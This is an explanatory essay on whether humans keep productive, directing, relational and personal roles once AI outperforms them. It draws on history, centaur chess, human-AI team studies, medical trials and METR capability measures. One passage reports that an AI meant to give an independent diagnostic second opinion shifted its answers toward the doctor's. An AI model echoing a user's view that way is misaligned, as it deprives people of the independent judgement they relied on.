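# Whether humans keep a meaningful role once AI surpasses them in every domain

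## The question and what "a role" can mean

Whether humans keep a meaningful role once artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses them in every domain is a question about what would remain for people to do and what standing they would have. The question predates computers, and economists approach it through wages and the demand for labour, while philosophers have asked more about authority, purpose and what makes a life go well. Answers differ widely, partly because writers expect different things from AI and partly because they mean different things by "a role".

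Narrow AI performs one kind of task, or a few very similar ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking web search results and playing chess as examples. General-purpose AI can perform or learn tasks across most domains, including tasks that did not exist when its developers built it. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition adopted in *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Compute means the computing resources on which AI runs, which economic models treat as an input to production, like labour.

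Only an AI system with both breadth, the range of tasks it can do, and height, how well it does them, would threaten people's usefulness in every domain. A chess program plays far above any human but can do nothing else, whereas a chatbot may handle thousands of kinds of request and do some of them worse than a specialist would. Writers often conflate breadth and height. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) still counted the chatbots of 2025 as narrow AI and kept the word "general" for a system able to do any cognitive task a human can. The same chatbots already count as general-purpose in Bengio and colleagues' usage.

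### The argument for obsolescence

People who expect humans to become obsolete seldom set out their reasoning in steps, but it has roughly this form:

1. People have a role only through what they can do better or more cheaply than any alternative.
2. AI will do everything better and more cheaply than people.
3. So people will have no role.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to deny premise 1 or premise 2.

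Premise 2 is a forecast, and its most careful wording comes from survey researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks' intrinsic advantages for humans, such as being accepted as a juror. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked a nearly identical question about occupations instead of tasks, the date moved to 2116, and they could not explain the gap. AI has since advanced so fast that neither date is much of a guide, but the gap suggests that even specialists have no settled idea of what it would mean for machines to do "everything".

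Premise 1 is a different kind of claim. It concerns what counts as a role and what makes one worth having, so benchmarks provide no evidence for or against it. There is some evidence that speakers tend to leave such claims unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI that guests had voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast. The guests stated about 95% of their forecasts outright but left around 40% of their definitions and value judgements implicit. In disputes over jobs and human extinction, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Values and definitions mattered much more in disputes about AI and human relationships. One podcast is a thin sample of public debate, but if the pattern holds more widely, it would help explain why people arguing about obsolescence so often go straight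 to what machines will be able to do.

Replies to the argument fall on either side of this distinction. Those who expect some tasks to remain impossible for machines, or too expensive to automate, deny premise 2. The spread of general-purpose AI counts against that reply. People displaced from one task by a machine used to move to another, but a system that can also learn the new task removes that option.

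Other writers grant premise 2 and look for a role anyway. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2025) supposes that machines perform every economically useful task more productively than people. He still finds three kinds of work for people: tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, tasks that customers prefer a human to do, and tasks that people believe a human morally ought to do. He has doubts about all three, because the remaining tasks might not pay a living wage, tastes can change, and moral objections to using a machine may weaken as its results improve.

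Comparative advantage is an argument against either premise 1 or premise 2, depending on what "more cheaply" means in premise 2. Having a comparative advantage means giving up less of other things to produce something than another producer would, even if one is worse at producing everything. If "more cheaply" means with fewer hours and materials, machines could produce everything more cheaply, but premise 1 fails because employing people would still be worthwhile. If it means giving up less of other things, machines cannot produce everything more cheaply, so premise 2 fails. Either way, the argument depends on compute being scarce, so that a machine busy with one task is unavailable for another.

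The remaining replies deny premise 1. Some defenders hold that the authority to set goals does not come from superior skill. Others hold that makers have a standing towards what they have made, or that a person can live well without being useful to anybody, perhaps in the care of something more capable.

### Five senses of "role"

Premise 1 is most plausible when "role" means a job. A person has this productive role when others need what their work contributes or find it worth paying for. A baker has it as long as the neighbours think the bread is good for the price, and can lose it to a better or cheaper bakery.

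A couple who hire a builder for their kitchen have a directing role. They set the builder's goal and can change it, even if neither of them can hang a cupboard door. The grandmother at a child's birthday party has a relational role, because the family wants her in particular and would not swap her for a more entertaining guest. A woman who founded a village choir thirty years ago keeps a creator's standing in it after she can no longer sing. The singers may feel that they owe her something, and she may feel answerable for what the choir has become.

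Then there is the man who practises the cello every evening, badly and for nobody else's benefit. He is living a life that matters to him, and the existence of better cellists has never been a reason for him to stop. (Bostrom has since pressed the harder case, in which machines make human effort unnecessary even in leisure and care.)

Premise 1 fits only the baker. The couple hired the builder because the builder is better at the work, and their own position does not depend on outdoing anyone. A defender of the premise could answer that the grandmother does do something better than any alternative, which is being herself. That would save premise 1 but make premise 2 false, since no machine, however capable, can be this grandmother. The instruction that Grace and colleagues gave about jurors helps keep the two premises separate. If premise 2 covers only the quality and cost of output, then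 the value of a human presence is an objection to premise 1.

Losing one of these roles need not mean losing another. A small child produces nothing and directs nobody, but its parents still want it. A conscript digging a trench has a productive role but doesn't decide where the trench goes. Retirement ends paid work for most people without ending their friendships or their right to vote. In practice, though, the roles depend on one another. Workers can put pressure on employers by striking because employers need their labour. A population whose labour nobody needed would lose that means of pressure over whoever, or whatever, was in charge, so losing the productive role first could weaken the directing role.

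### What it means for AI to "exceed" people

A machine may produce better output than a person and still go unused because it costs too much. Susskind points out that some robots fold laundry more productively than people do, but human cleaners cost so much less that it makes sense to keep employing them. A buyer may also accept a worse result from a machine if the price is low enough. Premise 2 therefore has to account for both quality and cost.

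The premise also leaves out the possibility that a machine does better alone than with a person. Researchers test for this by comparing a person alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. They express the result as an effect size, g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of many such experiments, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53, a medium-sized gain, across 1,955 comparisons. For 171 comparisons, the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, and the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by g = 0.35.

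An earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar average shortfall of 0.23, but the result varied with which partner was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination gained 0.46 when the person was stronger and lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

A human-AI pair should never do worse than the AI alone, because the person could accept whatever the AI produces. A loss probably means that people overrode the AI at the wrong moments, and a better-designed collaboration might prevent some of those mistakes. *AutoAnalysis* also reports very large variation between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. Still, if AI overtakes people at more tasks, there will be more tasks of the kind where human help has so far made results worse.

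This meaning is the harshest for human workers. A person who is merely worse or more expensive than a machine can accept lower pay, but one whose involvement spoils the result is not worth having on the team even for free. They might still be useful working apart from the machine.

### From Butler to Good

In 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, raised the question in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He asked what sort of creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler thought man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off tame than wild. More than a century later, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton also described machines as heirs.

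Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. People would therefore keep a productive role but lose the directing one. It is hard to tell how far Butler was joking. The letter ends by calling for people to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought in 1951 that staying in control of thinking machines would not protect human pride. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, he wrote, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

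Butler wrote that the breeding of machines would "remain always in our hands", then allowed a few lines later that machines might in time do it themselves. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that they would. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good had already concluded in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". He thought that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on the machines, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human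 beings.

The best-known sentence on this question comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which calls the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The quotation in the MIRI primer ends there, so it reads like a promise of leisure. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints the rest of the sentence, a proviso that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Under that proviso, people keep the directing role only if the machine helps them to. Good still wanted the machine built soon, and believed that human survival depended on it.

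### An early survey of researchers

Emerj, a firm that studies the business uses of AI, interviewed 32 researchers with doctorates for *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* It asked whether humans would still matter after the "singularity", a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024), a round-up of such polls, dates the survey to 2019, about three years before the release of ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 63% said that humans would still have a role, 33% were highly uncertain, and one was sure that humans would become irrelevant. These percentages fit 27 answers (17, 9 and 1) better than 32, so a few of the researchers probably didn't answer the question.

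The sample is too small to support strong conclusions, and Emerj warned in *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* that people who take the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond. The respondents' reasons are more informative than the totals. About 22% expected people to act as managers, either choosing AI's purposes or using it like any other tool. Another 30% foresaw a niche for humans among other kinds of intelligence, and 22% thought the outcome depended on choices people had yet to make.

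Respondents who agreed that humans would have a role had different roles in mind. Alex Lu argued that machines lack any purpose or motivation of their own, so humans would go on driving the world. Robin Hanson, an economist, pictured biological humans as rich capitalists who direct the spending of their wealth from a distance. Both describe a directing role, but Lu's would belong to everyone and Hanson's only to owners; Andras Kornai expected the rich to live comfortably and the poor to be ignored. Pieter Mosterman trusted in human creativity and emotional intelligence, which assumes humans would keep the productive role and so denies premise 2. Joscha Bach addressed whether humans could compete, rather than Lu's question of purpose. He thought it unlikely that human minds would play an important part, because to compete with optimised AI they would have to change until nothing relevantly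 human remained.

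## What happens to people when a specialised tool surpasses them

People who doubt that AI will make humans obsolete often point to older machines. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any mathematician, and a crane lifts more than any weightlifter, yet mathematics and building sites still need people. As an argument, the tool analogy runs as follows:

1. Calculators, cranes and many other machines far exceed people at what they do.
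2. Those machines did not make people irrelevant.
3. AI resembles those machines in whatever respect explains why they did not.
4. So AI will not make people irrelevant either.

Specialised machines are better than people at the tasks they were built for, but whether people stayed relevant depends on which people we consider. It is hard to judge how closely these cases resemble AI without knowing why people still had so much to do.

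When a structural engineer uses a calculator to check whether a beam will hold, it outdoes her at one step, and the quick arithmetic makes her better at the job as a whole. She still decides that the question needs answering, supplies the beam's dimensions and the weight of the floor above, and fits the result together with the soil report, the budget and the architect's wish for large windows. She also judges the result, and if it calls for an impossibly thick beam, she knows that she pressed a wrong key.

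A calculator a thousand times faster would not change her position, because faster arithmetic does not help with soil reports. The tool's narrowness protects her, but a general-purpose system might take over the other steps as well.

Some people use the analogy to defend the value of striving rather than people's usefulness. A reader of Tom Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* commented that "humans strive; they don't just perform", and that Olympic champions do not make it pointless for anyone else to run. The reader may well be right that people still have a reason to strive, but that doesn't give anyone else a reason to pay them for it.

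### Human computers

For most of its history, the English word "computer" meant a person who did calculations. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that such a person follows fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes the job at Langley, an American government laboratory for aircraft research. Engineers did their own calculations until 1935, when the laboratory set up a pool of five women to do them. By 1946 the computing department had trained about 400. The women read pressure measurements off photographic film from the wind tunnels, ran the calculations with slide rules and desk machines, and plotted the results. The engineers used the plots to design the next tests.

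According to a 1942 laboratory document, the pool of women who did the calculations got more done in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day. The engineers had therefore already been far surpassed at calculation before electronic machines took it over, and it did them no harm, because they still chose the tests and decided what the results meant. When the machines could do the women's calculations, the women's profession became obsolete, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) puts it, while the engineers in the same buildings kept their role.

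The change was slow. Langley acquired an electronic computer in 1947 and was still hiring people as computers twenty years later. Meanwhile, some of the women took on new work that the machines had created. One group at Langley, under Sara Bullock, programmed the 1947 machine. Brynn Holland writes for History.com that most of the male engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California distrusted electronic computers and dismissed programming as women's work, so the human computers became the laboratory's first programmers. Others checked the machines' results. Before orbiting the Earth in 1962, the astronaut John Glenn wanted the mathematician Katherine Johnson to verify the electronic calculations. The Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* links such requests to a time when people did not yet fully trust the machines, which may explain why the checking work did not last.

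The electronic computer did not make humanity or the engineers irrelevant, but the job of human computer disappeared. Some of the women who held that job did well. Christine Darden, whom Langley hired as a computer in 1967, moved to research on sonic booms, took a doctorate and became an engineer. Anyone who uses the tool analogy to reassure a particular worker has to show that the worker will find another job, and humanity's survival is not evidence of that.

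The human computers are also an unusually favourable case, and the famous careers among them are unlikely to be typical. Most of those at Langley had at least a bachelor's degree, and men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on $2,600 a year, when a junior computer earned $1,440. Many of the women were probably capable of more demanding work from the start, but their employer had kept them out of it. When machines took over the calculating, the women could move up into programming and engineering because no machine could yet do that work.

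### Chess with a machine partner

Machines surpassed people at the whole task of playing chess, so the game is a cleaner test of what a person can still add. In 1985, before he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that evaluated 200 million moves a second. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov called Deep Blue a "$10 million alarm clock" and noted that by then a $50 home computer program would crush most grandmasters.

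Kasparov also rejected a popular version of the tool analogy, which holds that chess survives for the same reason that people still run footraces despite cars. People do still follow human chess, but he objected that chess programs, known as engines, change how people play, whereas cars do not help anyone run faster. He responded to Deep Blue by combining human and machine play. In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both players could consult an engine. It ended 3–3.

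Players soon called such a partnership a "centaur", and for some years centaurs were the strongest chess players in the world. "Freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. In 2005, two American amateurs who were good at running chess software won one against a field that included grandmasters. That year the German correspondence player Arno Nickel also played Hydra, the most powerful chess computer of the time, winning two games and drawing one in games that lasted months.

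The human contribution in centaur chess was often modest. The economist Tyler Cowen recalls in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that the person usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, rather than adding chess judgement of their own. People could do more in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines freely. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes one of his own games, in which the engines of the day favoured a line that left White a pawn ahead. The extra pawn was worthless because Black could set up an unbreakable blockade, which lay further ahead than the engines could search. Edwards understood this, played a different move and won.

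Sources disagree about when centaurs, teams of a human and an engine, lost their advantage over engines alone. In 2013 Cowen already found it hard to see much benefit from the human partner. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a large freestyle tournament and the best centaur came third, though Kasparov maintained that year that a centaur with a good operator could still beat the top machines. By Edwards's account, the advantage lasted longer in correspondence chess, until engines based on neural networks ended it around 2021. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with a margin of twelve. Strong events now often end with every game drawn.

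All those draws show that people had stopped adding anything, but not that they made the engines worse. Since then, even the choice between programs has been automated. Cowen's example is a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten differently trained players and switches when one gets stuck. It played better than the company's best-known chess program, AlphaZero, did alone.

The essayist Gwern predicted in 2018 that no useful human-machine partnership would last more than ten years, since humans would soon be "only a liability". In the discussion under *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a commenter objected that one cannot generalise from games with limited options and complete information. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from them either. That is a fair response to anyone who offered centaurs as proof of a lasting partnership, but it doesn't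 answer the objection. A chess engine has all the relevant information because it is all on the board, whereas in other fields a person may know something the machine doesn't have.

### When adding a person helps

Suppose that a machine answers correctly in a share *a* of cases, and that a person sees each answer and may overrule it. Let *r* be the share of all cases in which the person replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and *s* the share in which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The two together are then right in

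*a* + *r* − *s*

of cases, and the person improves the system only if *r* is larger than *s*. The most that *r* can be is 1 − *a*, while *s* can be as large as *a*. So as the machine gets better, a person has less to correct and more to spoil.

Suppose a machine answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person overrules one answer in ten at random. This corrects 0.5% of the answers but makes another 9.5% wrong, so accuracy falls to 86%. To improve on the machine's accuracy, the person needs information it lacks, or at least a tendency to make different mistakes, and must also know when to overrule it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that a joint research system should settle in advance which partner has information the other lacks, and when to accept an AI's recommendation without review.

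*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people improved on an AI's accuracy in one task and reduced it in another. The interface and pool of participants were the same for both tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, well above either partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. This hypothesis would explain why the teams in their meta-analysis gained where the human was the stronger partner and lost where the AI was.

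The meta-analysis drew 370 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Compared with the better partner working alone, teams did worse when choosing between fixed options (an effect size of −0.27) and better when creating open-ended work such as a text or an image (0.19), although the gain alone was not statistically significant. About 85% of the results came from choices between options. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the average shortfall describes that arrangement in particular.

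Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams slightly outperformed the better partner working alone, but with only four effect sizes, the result could easily be chance. *AutoAnalysis* also found an association between dividing the labour and better team results, in a much larger sample that includes only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. Its analysis of such factors is exploratory, and experimenters may simply have divided the tasks that suited division. Still, the engineer and her calculator work together this way, each doing a separate part without overriding the other.

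### Experts with AI against AI alone

The most direct recent evidence on whether an expert still adds something to an AI comes from medicine. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well on its own. Poor prompting was one suspected cause. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 for joint diagnosis, described in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The doctor and the AI each assessed a written case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis.

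The seventy American doctors who took part scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 82% when they gave their own opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not statistically significantly different from the teams' scores. Better design had thus removed most of the earlier gap between doctors working with AI and the AI alone, but there was no sign that adding a doctor improved on the AI's score.

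The trial also showed a problem with using AI for a second opinion. The AI was supposed to list its diagnoses independently, but in a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's answers seem to have shifted towards the doctor's, which would make the second opinion less valuable.

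In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in 64.3% of cases, and those who were initially right overruled its wrong answer in 64.6%.

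The published counts imply that the AI's answers were right about 87% of the time, so the physicians working with it would have scored higher by accepting every one. The model was not particularly strong, since the same system running on GPT-5 scored 93% on a larger set of similar questions.

The physicians decided whether to overrule the AI by judging whether its cited sources seemed to support its answer. This was sensible, since the AI was right far more often when they did. But when a wrong answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians who had been right abandoned their own answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, but the problem is probably general, because the mistakes that remain in an AI's answers are likely to be the ones that look convincing.

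Experts can also give a machine too little weight. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI did better than 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet showing them its readings did not improve their accuracy on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, blamed the radiologists' tendency to discount the AI, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that they also treated its reading as independent of their own. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases in which it is confident and leaving the rest to doctors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people judging how tutors praise their pupils, experienced tutors often overrode the AI's correct suggestions, while people with no tutoring experience followed its advice more consistently and benefited from it.

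The one substantial counterexample is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), which used 40,762 diagnoses by physicians of 2,133 written cases and gave the same cases to five language models. The five models together outperformed 85% of physicians, but adding even one physician's answer to theirs raised accuracy. The physicians made different mistakes from the models. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30–38% of the time.

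In this study, a formula combined the answers, weighting each source by its past accuracy, so the physicians supplied information without having to judge when to trust the machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise found that collecting human and AI judgements separately and then combining them worked better than showing people the AI's advice, for both strong and weak performers. It seems that people can remain useful as a source of evidence after they stop being useful as supervisors, but it is unclear how long this will last. The models in Zöller and colleagues' study, including GPT-4, dated from 2024 or earlier and missed the correct diagnosis entirely in 34–54% of cases. A model that missed far fewer would leave much less for a physician to add.

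In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, keeping doctors in the loop to catch its errors is likely to make care worse. They said this could apply to some, perhaps many, medical tasks by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that two of the four have financial interests in medical AI. The trials give their argument some support, but less than Emanuel and his co-authors suggest. Everett and colleagues found no significant loss from involving a doctor, and a review of clinical studies by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), concluded only that doctors with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

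John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. His question is about what patients want, and a patient might prefer a doctor who is less accurate than the model.

A stronger reply is that most of these experiments begin with a written case. Somebody has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and written them down, so the comparison mainly measures how well people judge an answer. Gathering that information is a separate job, and machines have begun to do parts of it. In 159 simulated consultations that Emanuel and co-authors cite, physicians rated Google's medical AI, AMIE, favourably for drawing out patients' complaints 97% of the time, against 50% for human doctors.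 People are still needed for surgery and colonoscopy, which current robots cannot perform alone.

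## Why general-purpose intelligence is a different case

When electronic computers took over the calculating at Langley, some of the women who had done it became programmers, because no machine could yet write programs. Displaced workers have often moved to tasks that remained or to new ones that the machine had created. They can do this because human intelligence is general. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", meaning a capacity that helps its owner acquire other capacities. A specialized ability, such as a bat's echolocation, does not help its owner learn a different kind of work.

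An AI with the same meta-capability could follow displaced workers to whatever they did next. The argument from generality runs as follows:

1. People who lose a task to a machine keep a productive role only by moving to a task that they do better or more cheaply than machines.
2. General-purpose AI will be able to learn any task they could move to, including tasks that do not exist yet.
3. It will learn those tasks at least as quickly as people do, and then do them better and more cheaply.
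4. So people who lose a task to a machine will have no productive role to move to.

Economists who rely on comparative advantage would question the first premise, as would anyone who expects customers to pay for work because a human does it. The other two premises are about machines, and the argument needs both, because a machine that could do many kinds of work but none of them well would not threaten anyone's role.

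Speed also matters, because if AI needed thirty years to master each new occupation, a person could have a whole career in it first. Software has a large speed advantage because a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its compute allows, whereas every new nurse has to go through nursing school.

In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape being flooded by rising water. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social skill on the peaks. A narrow tool floods one area, and the people who worked there can move to other work nearby. General-purpose AI raises the water everywhere, including over kinds of work that don't exist yet, so moving to other work only delays displacement. However, the picture's single water level wrongly suggests that machines advance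 evenly.

### How capable AI was in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how far general-purpose AI has come. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

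*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can manage. It does not say how long the AI works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

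In March 2025, the longest tasks that AI models could complete were ones that take a person about an hour. METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

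The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

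Each doubling of an AI's time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

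A long horizon does not mean AI can do most jobs. METR compares its agents with a person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer on their first day, and an experienced employee would often do the same task much faster. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can usually score the results. Most jobs involve other people and have no such score. When METR judged AI work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it, performance dropped substantially.

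Kinniment and colleagues therefore added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task asked models to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, however, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are few judgement tasks, and Faisal points out that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so nobody can yet fit a reliable trend to models' performance on them.

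Data from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary work is much harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), compares figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, by Faisal's account. Extrapolating from METR's chart to the same models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done as the employee described them, an objection Naam discusses, but a gap this large would be hard to explain that way alone.

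These results support the premise that AI can learn new tasks, but the support is much stronger for tasks where a computer can check the answer than for tasks where a person has to judge it. Even in AI research, which developers have strong incentives to automate, people still had work to do. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" within a year is a reason not to assume that judgement will always require humans, but it is weak evidence about when that might change.

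### Kelly's objection that intelligence has no single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and a squirrel by intelligence, because intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly expected AIs to exceed people in many respects, but thought no single AI would do everything better.

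Kelly is right that there is no obvious way to add up such abilities, but the argument from generality does not require a total. Suppose we list every ability relevant to work and give a person the scores *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, and a machine the scores *m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃. The machine exceeds the person in every domain if

*m*ᵢ > *p*ᵢ for every *i*.

This approach compares memory only with memory and drafting only with drafting. Neither the squirrel nor the human exceeds the other in this sense, so the question of which is smarter may well have no answer. That does not mean the same is true of a machine and a human.

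Kelly also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything and specialists will always beat a "do everything" machine. That may be true, but people are generalists too. To take over a bookkeeper's work, a general-purpose AI has to be better than the bookkeeper, not better than a specialised accounting program. The trade-offs would protect people only if they kept machines below the human level in some domain, and Kelly gives no reason to expect that.

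In 2017 Kelly found no evidence that AI performance was growing exponentially by any measure. METR has since found some, but only for one group of abilities. The same models are weak at judgement, which is the kind of unevenness Kelly described.

Kelly's warning against "thinkism", the belief that progress requires only more intelligence, holds up better. Even brilliant physicists cannot discover a new particle without building a collider, and the time cells take to grow limits how quickly any AI could cure cancer. But the warning is less useful as a defence of human work, because a slow experiment provides a job for a person only if people are better at running it.

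Physical machines are perhaps Kelly's best example. As a class they outdo any human body, but no single machine can do everything an average person can. People have kept plenty of physical work alongside them, partly because a crane can't switch to drilling when the job calls for it, so somebody has to connect the machines. A large collection of specialised AIs might need people for the same reason.

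### Drexler's services and the place of the user

Generality is different from agency, though the two are easy to confuse. A system has agency when it pursues a goal over time and chooses its own steps. A sheepdog has a good deal of agency without much generality, and a reference library covers almost every subject but has no agency.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become fully general without any single system being a general agent. In his model, which he called comprehensive AI services, one system might translate, another design bridges and a third check the designs for faults. Each takes a limited request, works within limited time and resources, and delivers a result. Some services develop new ones, so when somebody asks for something that no existing system can do, the collection can produce a system that does it. The collection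 can therefore learn any task, although no part of it has lasting aims of its own.

A town council that wants to stop a river from flooding its high street could ask one AI service for designs, another for costs and a third for criticism of both, and then choose a scheme. The councillors would direct the work without needing to understand hydraulics, like the couple who hired a builder for their kitchen. So on Drexler's picture, AI could surpass people in every domain and still be something they use.

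A service that designs flood defences replaces the town's drainage engineer just as an agent would, and if the engineer retrains, the service that develops services can create one for the new job too. The argument from generality doesn't depend on agency, so removing agency doesn't weaken it. But Drexler's model does show that people could lose the productive role in every field without automatically losing the directing one.

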